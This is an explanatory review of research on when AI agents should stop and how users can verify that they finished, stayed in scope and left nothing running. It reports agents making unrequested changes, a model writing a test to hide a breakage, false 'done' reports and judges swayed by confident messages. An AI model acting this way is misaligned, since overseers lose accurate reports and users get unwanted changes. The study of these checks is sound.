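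They then removed that question and had GPT-4o ask a different one, trying again until the success rate was below 30%. Suppose a patient reports a racing heart, and the decisive question is whether it comes with sudden bouts of fear. The altered conversation might ask about childhood illnesses instead. It is as long as the original and differs only in the last exchange, but stopping there would be a mistake.

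Each original conversation was labelled "terminate" and its altered version "continue". GPT-4o also explained why each label was right. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Qwen model, training it further to reproduce the explanations and labels. The pairs supplied about 1,950 conversations. Earlier cut-off points, all labelled "continue", brought the total to about 4,780, 80% of them "continue" examples.

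### Why copying successful stops teaches shortcuts

Training the model to stop where successful runs stopped would be simpler, but the model could learn the wrong cue, because the conversation is usually long by then and the last reply may sound confident. If most good conversations end after about ten questions, "stop after about ten questions" fits the examples nearly as well as "stop when the symptoms settle the diagnosis" and is easier to learn. Length can't distinguish the two conversations in a CaRT pair, so the model has to use what the patient said.

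Liu and colleagues compared CaRT with plain fine-tuning on the same number of examples, sampled without regard to pairs. They plotted how likely each model was to stop as three conversations progressed. The original Qwen model rarely stopped. The model with plain fine-tuning became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. Models trained on CaRT's pairs were most likely to stop where the success rate jumped.

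The mathematical version of CaRT protects less well against this shortcut. In this version, a model works through a problem in stretches of reasoning, and the trained model decides after each stretch whether to stop. Changing one stretch seldom changes the outcome, so Liu and colleagues used an earlier point in the same solution as the "continue" example. That example is always shorter than the "stop" example, so the model could again use length to tell them apart.

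### What the pairs and the explanations add

Liu and colleagues compared each medical model with a rule that always stops after that model's average number of questions. CaRT led to more accurate diagnoses than its rule, while the original model and the plainly fine-tuned one did about as well as theirs, so those two gained little from deciding case by case. CaRT also stopped most often at exactly the point where the success rate jumped, although only 51 test conversations had such a point.

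On skin-disease cases, which differed from the training cases, CaRT still beat the fixed rule, but by a smaller margin. The other two models did worse than the rule. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, CaRT was more accurate than both and used fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that the pairs mattered most. The explanations brought a smaller but consistent improvement. Having the model also state its confidence helped simpler versions slightly but made no significant difference to the full method.

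Another test is less favorable to the explanations. Liu and colleagues gave three models 102 conversations, made up of originals and altered versions. They also trained a simple classifier to make the same decision from each model's activations.

| Model | Correct decisions by the model | Correct decisions by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Trained on pairs | 84.9% | 64.5% |
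| Trained on pairs with explanations | 66.3% | 77.4% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that explanations help the model generalise. But that column is based on about 31 test conversations, so the gap between the two trained models amounts to only four conversations. The model trained without explanations was much better at the decision itself.

For the medical test, Liu and colleagues also removed every conversation whose success rate never reached 10%, so their results don't show whether CaRT would give up when no further question could help.

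### Ending a search that no longer helps

Xiong and colleagues intervene during reinforcement learning instead of preparing examples in advance. Their method, DeepControl, trains agents that answer questions with a search engine. It gives the results of each search a utility:

*U* = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Novelty measures how much the results add to what the agent has already read, effectiveness measures how much they help with the question, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two measures. If *U* stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, a controller sends the agent the message "Stop searching".

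Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the controller waits for two low scores. With utilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, it ends the search after the fourth score. With 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it ends the search after the third, and the agent misses the best result. Waiting for more low scores makes this mistake rarer but allows more useless searches.

A second rule guards against stopping too soon. If the agent tries to answer when its recent searches have been useful but it still gives the correct answer a low score, the controller prompts it to search once more. The controller intervenes often early in training and not at all by the end, so the finished agent decides when to stop without it.

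With a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepControl answered an average of 47.9% of questions correctly across seven test sets. That is 4.7 points higher than the stronger of two models from Search-R1, a method that rewards only the final answer. The 9.4-point gain that the paper reports is over the weaker model. Part of the 4.7-point gain comes from a separate feature that lets the agent see the start of a passage before deciding whether to read the rest.

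The best evidence about stopping comes from a test on a smaller model. Xiong and colleagues let the trained agent choose when to stop, then either forced it to search once more or removed its last search.

| Question set | Agent's own choice | One more search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

Removing a search reduced accuracy five to nine times as much as adding one. The agent therefore stops at a reasonable point on average, but the averages don't show whether it stopped correctly on any particular question. They also leave out the time and money an extra search takes.

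DeepControl taught the agent to search less on one benchmark and more on another. On Natural Questions, the agent averaged 1.6 searches per question, compared with 2.0 for an agent trained without the controller. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires several facts, it averaged 2.4 instead of 1.8. Xiong and colleagues also sorted 200 HotpotQA failures by cause and found that removing the stop and continue messages mainly increased failures due to too little searching. The messages may therefore have helped more by preventing premature stops than by ending long searches.

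The reward alone did not produce this improvement. DeepControl's reward includes penalties for misusing tools and ignoring the controller. Agents trained with that reward but no controller averaged 30.3% on the seven sets. Agents trained with the controller but rewarded only for the final answer reached 35.5%, and agents trained with the controller and DeepControl's full reward reached 41.1%.

### Choosing how many tools to provide

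Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, train a small separate program to make one stopping decision before the agent starts work. Another program has already ranked the available tools by how useful they are likely to be. The method, CAM-DF, decides how far down the list to go. The payoff from providing a set of tools *A* is

*U*(*A*) = *S*(*A*) − λ × (total cost of the tools in *A*)

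where *S*(*A*) is 1 if *A* includes every tool the task needs and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the costs matter. At each point on the list, the method considers

Δ = payoff from stopping here − best payoff from any longer list

and stopping is right when Δ is zero or more.

Suppose each tool costs 1, λ is 0.12, and the task needs the first and fourth tools. The payoffs from providing zero to five tools are 0, −0.12, −0.24, −0.36, 0.52 and 0.40. After three tools, Δ is −0.36 − 0.52 = −0.88, so the program should continue. After four, Δ is 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, so it should stop. Under a rule based only on the next step, the program would provide no tools, because the first tool lowers the payoff without completing the task.

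Nobody can calculate Δ for a new task, because that requires knowing which tools the task needs. CAM-DF learns from past tasks to predict whether Δ is negative, using the tools' scores, their costs, and its position on the list. During training, each mistake is weighted in proportion to the payoff it loses. In the example, stopping after three tools has a weight of 0.88 and adding a fifth has a weight of 0.12, so the premature stop counts about seven times as much. Feng and colleagues prove that, with this weighting, the best possible classifier stops when the expected value of Δ is positive and continues when it is negative.

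Whether the next tool is worth adding is a different question from whether the agent probably has enough tools. Suppose two lists each have a 60% chance of including every necessary tool. The next tool has a 30% chance of completing the first list and a 2% chance of completing the second. If adding it reduces the payoff by 0.12 in either case, it is worth adding only to the first. In simulated retail tasks where every tool reduced the payoff by the same amount, CAM-DF had an average payoff of 0.400, compared with 0.352 for a method that stopped once it was confident enough in the current list. Perfect knowledge of the necessary tools would have given 0.513.

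Feng and colleagues also ran an agent on the retail tasks. It succeeded 67% of the time with an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools, and 58% of the time with all seven. That difference could be chance, so the result shows that the agent can manage with fewer tools, but not that fewer tools help. Removing one necessary tool cut success from 67% to 24%. The full evaluation covered 1,343 tasks in five areas. In most areas, CAM-DF's advantage was clearest when some tools cost more than others, but the 28 airline tasks were too few to show an advantage.

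If the penalty λ is high, this formula can score stopping too early above finishing the task. At λ = 0.20, a task that needs the sixth tool is worth at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the program learns to provide no tools and let the task fail. CAM-DF also fixes its choice before any tool runs and leaves the language model unchanged, so it limits what the agent can do but doesn't teach it when to finish.

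### Changing the reward directly

A terminal reward gives an agent little reason to stop promptly, so developers can also try adding to it. The simplest addition is a penalty for each step. In the mathematics experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a deduction for each tool call reduced the number of calls by more than half but lowered accuracy on one of three tests.

A step penalty is riskier if it also applies to failed runs. Suppose eight runs all fail, four by giving up after two steps and four after 20 steps of real work, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01. The rewards are −0.02 and −0.20. GRPO compares rewards within the group, so the runs that gave up early get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, which strongly encourages giving up. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the penalty only to correct answers. Their version still favors the quickest successful runs,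 including any that skipped a check and happened to be right.

Length penalties work similarly but count tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude from earlier research that these penalties reduce needlessly long reasoning, but that models trained under strict limits generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks. A limit that suits the training problems may be too short for harder ones, and a model that has learned to obey it will then stop too early. Tokens are also a poor measure of how much an agent does, since the command to delete a folder is shorter than a message asking whether to delete it.

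A third option is to reward the stopping decision itself. Liu and colleagues tried this after fine-tuning, giving a reward of +1 for each correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for each wrong one. The medical model performed well but tended to have longer conversations. The mathematical model also reasoned for slightly longer, with no gain in accuracy.

The training data may explain the drift. Because about 80% of the examples called for continuing, a model that always continued would earn an average reward of about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per decision. Training mostly on "terminate" examples would instead push a model toward stopping too early. The reward also counted stopping as correct once the chance of a right diagnosis reached 50%, so nothing in the reward favored waiting for 95%. A developer could raise that threshold or weight errors by their consequences, as CAM-DF does.

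The last option is to let training episodes continue past the goal, so that the agent practises leaving finished work alone. A simulated kitchen would keep running after the robot put the cup on the table, and the robot would lose reward if it picked the cup up again. The grid experiment by Pardo and colleagues offers some indirect support, because an agent whose input included the remaining time learned to stay put when it had too little time left to reach a goal. Agents can therefore learn to do nothing when that earns the most reward, but this doesn't show that they would recognize a finished task.

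CaRT's medical training gives the model no practice at stopping after it has missed the right moment. Its examples come only from the point where the success rate jumps or from earlier in the conversation. Adding later points labeled "terminate" would be a simple way to test whether such practice helps.

Too much training on inaction could teach the agent to do nothing at all. If a task takes ten steps and the episode runs for another 90, an agent that never moves makes the right choice in 90% of all steps. Rewarding inaction only after completion would help, as would pairing each finished scene with a nearly identical unfinished one. The training also has to include the stop action, because if the agent learns only to wait, the harness will keep calling the model.

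### From gathering information to changing the world

An unnecessary question or search wastes time and may distract the model but changes little else, whereas an unnecessary edit or message can do lasting damage. The small loss of accuracy from one extra search in DeepControl is therefore a poor guide to the harm from one extra action in someone's files.

Training examples are also harder to make for agents that act. Liu and colleagues could test any point in a conversation by giving the text to a diagnostic model. For an agent that edits a calendar, researchers would have to recreate the calendar as it stood at each point and check it, which is practical in a simulator but not in a live account.

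The CaRT method could still be adapted to use pairs of runs that are identical until the last tool result. For example, an agent that has moved a meeting and notified the participants should stop if every notice goes through, but try again if two addresses return errors. CaRT, DeepControl and CAM-DF were not tested on such pairs.

Even this training would not keep an agent within its scope, since an agent can delete somebody else's appointment and still stop on time. To reduce unrequested changes, Do and colleagues used rules and narrower tools rather than training the model.

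### What developers ask of their models

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defined a stop signal called "end_turn" (OpenAI, 2025). The model sets it to true to stop acting and return control to the application, which otherwise keeps calling the model. The definition does not require the task to be complete.

The same version warned about a model that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask when appropriate, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

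OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent one of five core values. This should discourage models from reading requests so literally that they cause damage, but a model that infers what users want may also infer permission they never gave. OpenAI says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

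*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several passages on the scope of a model's actions. Under these, a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made. If it sees an opportunity the user might want, it should check before acting. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, and it should support attempts to correct it or shut it down. It should also treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise.

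Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which used to be at the "root" level, where nobody could override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change but notes that it may make no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

These passages state aims, and there is little public evidence that training achieves them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec and is exploring new training methods. OpenAI's published tests of how well its models follow the Spec cover only text conversations, and the company measures agents' behavior internally.

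Anthropic says the constitution it wrote for its Claude models is a crucial part of training and directly shapes their behavior, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Neither company's statement gives a rate at which trained agents stop on time or stay within scope. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's scope test shows that this behavior can change greatly from one model to the next, but comparing two finished models does not show which part of their training made the difference.

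## How can someone check that an agent stopped where it should?

A user has to verify that the task is complete, that nothing outside its scope changed, and that no process is still running, because neither an agent's report nor its training guarantees that it stopped in the right place. These are separate checks, since any one of the three can be false when the other two are true.

### Three checks on one small task

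Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a function in `dates.py` accept day-first dates and to add a test for it. The agent edits the function, adds the test and reports that everything passes. It has also upgraded a library listed in `requirements.txt` and left a program running that reruns the tests whenever a file changes.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The task is complete | Run the existing tests, plus new ones that someone other than the agent wrote from the request | All pass |
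| Nothing outside the scope changed | Compare every file with a copy made before the run | Three files differ, but the request covers only two |
| No process is still running | Compare live processes and scheduled jobs with lists made before the run | The test program is still running |

The function works, but the user still has a library to restore and a program to shut down.

It makes sense to look for live processes before comparing files, because a running program could change a file after the comparison. The tests should run last, in a copy of the project, because they often leave files behind. After any later edit, the tests need to run again. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) builds this rule into an agent that writes formal proofs, so each edit invalidates the previous compiler result.

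### Testing the final state

The agent's own tests aren't enough. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, describes a run in which the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test confirming that the interface was gone. The new test passed, but an existing test failed.

Existing tests also catch damage that a test of the requested change would miss. In 115 *RepoClean* runs, the agent broke at least one test file that had passed before. In 72 of those runs, it also fixed at least one that had been failing.

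### Comparing before and after

A test of the final state can miss unrequested changes, such as a duplicate record, as *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges about its own tests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also checks for unrequested changes. For each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A fixed program extracts the agent's successful changes from the log and replays them on a copy of the starting data to see whether they achieve the goal. It then flags every change not on the list, apart from a few bookkeeping entries.

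Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests where the agent should have asked first, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. Even a precise list leaves some disagreement about scope. Three outside reviewers agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but they could not settle some others.

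For a coding task, the list would name files, here `dates.py` and its test file. A comparison with the version-control tool Git would flag `requirements.txt`, but by default it leaves out files that Git is set to ignore and everything outside the project folder. Comparing files also won't show an email the agent sent or a password it read, so the user needs a log of those actions too.

People can review changes too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that lists every changed file after each command and holds the changes until the user accepts them. In one test, the agent judged some unexpected changes to be harmless fixes, but the user could still reject them. In *Rasoi* (2026), developers used diagrams of their code before and after an edit. One developer, who had asked an agent to make a system "more robust", noticed that the agent had removed a warning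 sound.

### Looking for live processes

A stop action ends the model's run but not necessarily the programs it started. In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) interrupted three Claude Code sessions by killing only the main process of each. Three other processes survived and kept 525 MiB of memory in use. Two tools designed to end all of a session's processes left none running.

The agent's own list of tasks may also be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026), which tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, reports that a task can keep running after a reported stop because the task's ID may refer to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. It also reports that resuming a session can keep a scheduled task alive. A user should therefore check the operating system's list of processes and jobs.

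A process can also detach from the agent that started it. Muku's tool records the processes once a second. It found all ten that Muku had deliberately detached, but it would miss one that detached before the first recording. For a small task, it is simpler to run the agent in a disposable virtual machine and delete the machine afterward, though this doesn't remove any jobs the agent scheduled elsewhere.

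Harnesses can do some of this cleanup. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that signals a whole group of processes to stop, waits five seconds and then kills any still running. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), an agent has to stop its helper agents before it reports its own exit, and any failed cleanup stays visible. Some processes should keep running, such as a web server that the user asked the agent to start.

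### How Evidence-Carrying Termination works

*When May an Agent Stop?* describes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), a completion gate for questions that an agent answers from tool results, such as how many support tickets the two teams in the Leeds office closed in March.

1. **The contract** states what a complete answer must contain. Here it is one number, the sum of one result per team, for Leeds in March. The agent can't write or change the contract during the run.
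2. **The evidence ledger** holds a receipt for each tool call, recording the result, whether the call succeeded, and which place and dates it covers. The receipts for the two teams show 410 and 385.
3. **The certificate** is the agent's request to stop. It gives the answer, 795, along with the receipts it relies on and the operation that combines them. It also includes codes computed from the task description and the ledger, which no longer match if either has changed.
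4. **The deterministic check** is a fixed program. It confirms that the codes match, that every required answer is present, and that each receipt exists, records a successful call and covers the right place and dates. It then repeats the calculation. Since 410 + 385 = 795, the run may end.

If the agent had written 759, used April's figures or left out a team, the program would have returned "continue" with a reason. The check doesn't use a language model, so a persuasive explanation can't affect it. But passing only shows that the answer follows from the recorded evidence, so the answer will still be wrong if the ticket system holds bad data.

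### What the ECT experiments found

The first experiment used 36 synthetic tasks, each with eight versions containing different faults. ECT approved none of the 288 faulty versions. The main comparison, a completion check from an existing agent program, approved 252. Both approved all 36 fault-free versions.

The existing check was a weak baseline, since it approved exactly as many faulty versions as a rule that accepts the agent's "done". A language model that read the full log approved only 56 of them, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 sound answers. The faults closely matched the errors ECT was built to detect, so ECT's perfect score mostly confirms that the program works as designed.

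Removing one part of ECT at a time showed which parts mattered in this test. ECT approved 36 faulty versions without the check for required answers, 36 without the repeated calculation, and 12 without the check of places and dates. Removing the check that tool calls had succeeded, or the check that receipts existed, let none through because other parts caught the same faults. None of the eight faults tested the rule about which operations are allowed.

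The second experiment used new tasks and a live agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent attempted each task from two starting points, one with all the evidence it needed and one with some of it missing. The main results cover 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point.

| What decides when to stop | Premature stops with evidence missing (of 66) | Refusals with evidence complete (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) |
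|---|---|---|---|
| Existing check | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Existing check with its full controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model with full log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 |

ECT prevented premature stops here without reducing the number of tasks completed. Compared with the full controller, each run took 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. These figures exclude the work of writing the contracts.

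An agent that is kept from stopping early may still fail to finish, though. If ECT completed all 66 runs that started with full evidence, as its lack of refusals suggests, it completed only 31 of the other 66. The tasks were all questions about generated data, so the experiments don't show how well such a gate would work for an agent that edits files or sends messages.

### What zero failures prove

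A gate with no failures in 66 runs may still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, a gate that fails 2% of the time would have no failures in 66 runs about 26% of the time.

The usual upper limit is the rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

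*p* ≈ 3/*n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 66 independent runs, the limit is 3/66, or about 4.5%.

But these 66 runs were three attempts at each of 22 tasks, and attempts at the same task are likely to turn out alike. If they always do, there are effectively only 22 observations, and the limit rises to 3/22, or about 14%. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, the 66 runs are equivalent to about 66/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 33 independent ones, and the limit is about 9%. Nobody can estimate the correlation from these results, because none of the runs failed.

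The same rule gives about 1% for the 288 faulty versions, or 8% if only the 36 tasks are independent. We can't infer much about real use from either figure, because the researchers chose the faults. Repeating those cases would add no information, because the check always returns the same verdict on the same input. *When May an Agent Stop?* reports an interval of zero width for the difference in this experiment, from −87.5 to −87.5 percentage points. The interval has no width because the method resamples the tasks, which all had the same result, and not because the difference is known exactly.

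A developer would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to show that a gate's failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The runs would have to use tasks like those the agent will face. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

### When the contract leaves something out

*VReAct* (2026) notes that a deterministic gate will pass any error its rules don't cover. In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a language model turns the user's goal into steps, each with a check that a program can run, and the system can report "done" only after every check has passed. Deng proves that such a report is always true if no check passes wrongly and the checks together cover the whole goal.

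The second condition is hard to meet. In an early test, a weak model turned a request for a file named `hello.py` into a check for `hellopy.py`. It also replaced a request to reject five kinds of dangerous input with a single check for an error. The agent passed these checks and reported success, although the work was wrong.

Deng then added a review of the plan before the agent starts. In 1,050 runs, the system falsely reported success 0.95% of the time, compared with 25.05% for a similar system that doesn't enforce its checks. But the review stopped 866 of those runs before the agent had done anything. The system also made 750 attempts at real software repairs, each limited to ten minutes. None succeeded, and all five of its reports of success were false.

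A user who is told "done" will care more about how often such reports are wrong. Based on the figures, about 11% are wrong for Deng's system (10 of 90) and 47% for the other (263 of 556). The gate helps considerably, but much less than a comparison of 0.95% with 25.05% suggests.

### When the judge is a language model

A gate can use a language model to judge requirements that are hard to turn into fixed rules. The risk is that the agent's account will persuade the judge. In Advani's experiments, judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

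*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving the judge only the user's request and access to the computer. In one run, the agent had a complete copy of a calendar file, but the calendar itself contained only 8 of the 14 events. The judge inspected the calendar and sent the agent back to work. Eight of the judge's nine final rejections were correct.

The gate's approvals were much less reliable, since only 28 of the 96 runs it passed had fully succeeded. Most of the others contained a wrong value or a reasoning error, and a judge that reads the same sources in the same way as the agent will often make the same mistake. The gate was still worth having, because removing it lowered the share of tasks fully completed from 26.9% to 23.1%.

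It is easier to check whether an agent did what it says it did than whether it stopped where it should. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an assistant for cars with a gate that extracts from each reply the actions the assistant claims to have performed and verifies that each one took place. A similar gate would catch an agent that says it has notified everyone even though it never called the messaging tool, but it would miss a notice that the agent neither sent nor mentioned.

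### What completion gates leave open about overrun

A gate like ECT acts only when the agent asks to stop, so it does nothing about an agent that finished its work 20 steps ago and is still opening files. Wider research on agent failures has a similar gap. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of failure drawn from 55 studies. The list includes "Stopping Too Early" but has no entry for continuing after completion.

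A gate can prolong a run. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate correctly blocked a forbidden action, but the agent kept trying that action instead of finding a permitted plan and failed the task in all five attempts. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* limits such runs by ending them as failed after three consecutive replies that neither call a tool nor pass the completion check.

A developer can measure an overrun by replaying the log in a fresh copy of the project and running the completion test after each change. If the tests for the date function first pass at step 9 and the agent stops at step 14, the developer has five steps to examine, some of which may be sensible checks.

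A simpler check is to search the log for the most harmful repeats, which are repeated actions that create, send or pay for something. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool by its effects, so a program can do this search. The search would catch a second round of meeting notices but not an unnecessary edit.

The harness could also prevent overruns by running the completion test after every change and ending the run as soon as the test passes. This is safe only if the test covers the whole request; otherwise the run will end too early. The agent would also need a chance to clean up, for instance by shutting down the program that repeats the tests.

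### When the task changes during the run

Checks after a run can find overreach, but they can't undo a sent message. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) argues that an agent can keep a legitimate goal but exceed its original authority as it works around obstacles. Soto's remedy is external reauthorisation, where the surrounding system, not the agent, decides whether a new action is allowed when the task changes significantly. In the coding example, upgrading the library could be such a change. A harness can't easily judge which changes are significant, but it can pause the run whenever the agent tries to edit a file that isn't on the list.

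An agent can also lose track of its task when the harness clears or summarises a long conversation. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report about an agent that turned to an unrelated, malicious email task after such a reset and wrote scripts for it but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and its permissions before the agent can use another tool.

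In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling agents to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the benchmark doesn't simulate a full conversation in which the user answers and the agent continues.

### Tasks with no testable end

For a request like "improve this codebase", the user can set a measurable condition, such as a page that loads in under a second, but the agent may meet it in a way the user dislikes, such as removing the images. Without such a condition, the user has to set a budget and judge the result. Comparing files and listing live processes still work for such requests, because neither depends on a definition of "finished".
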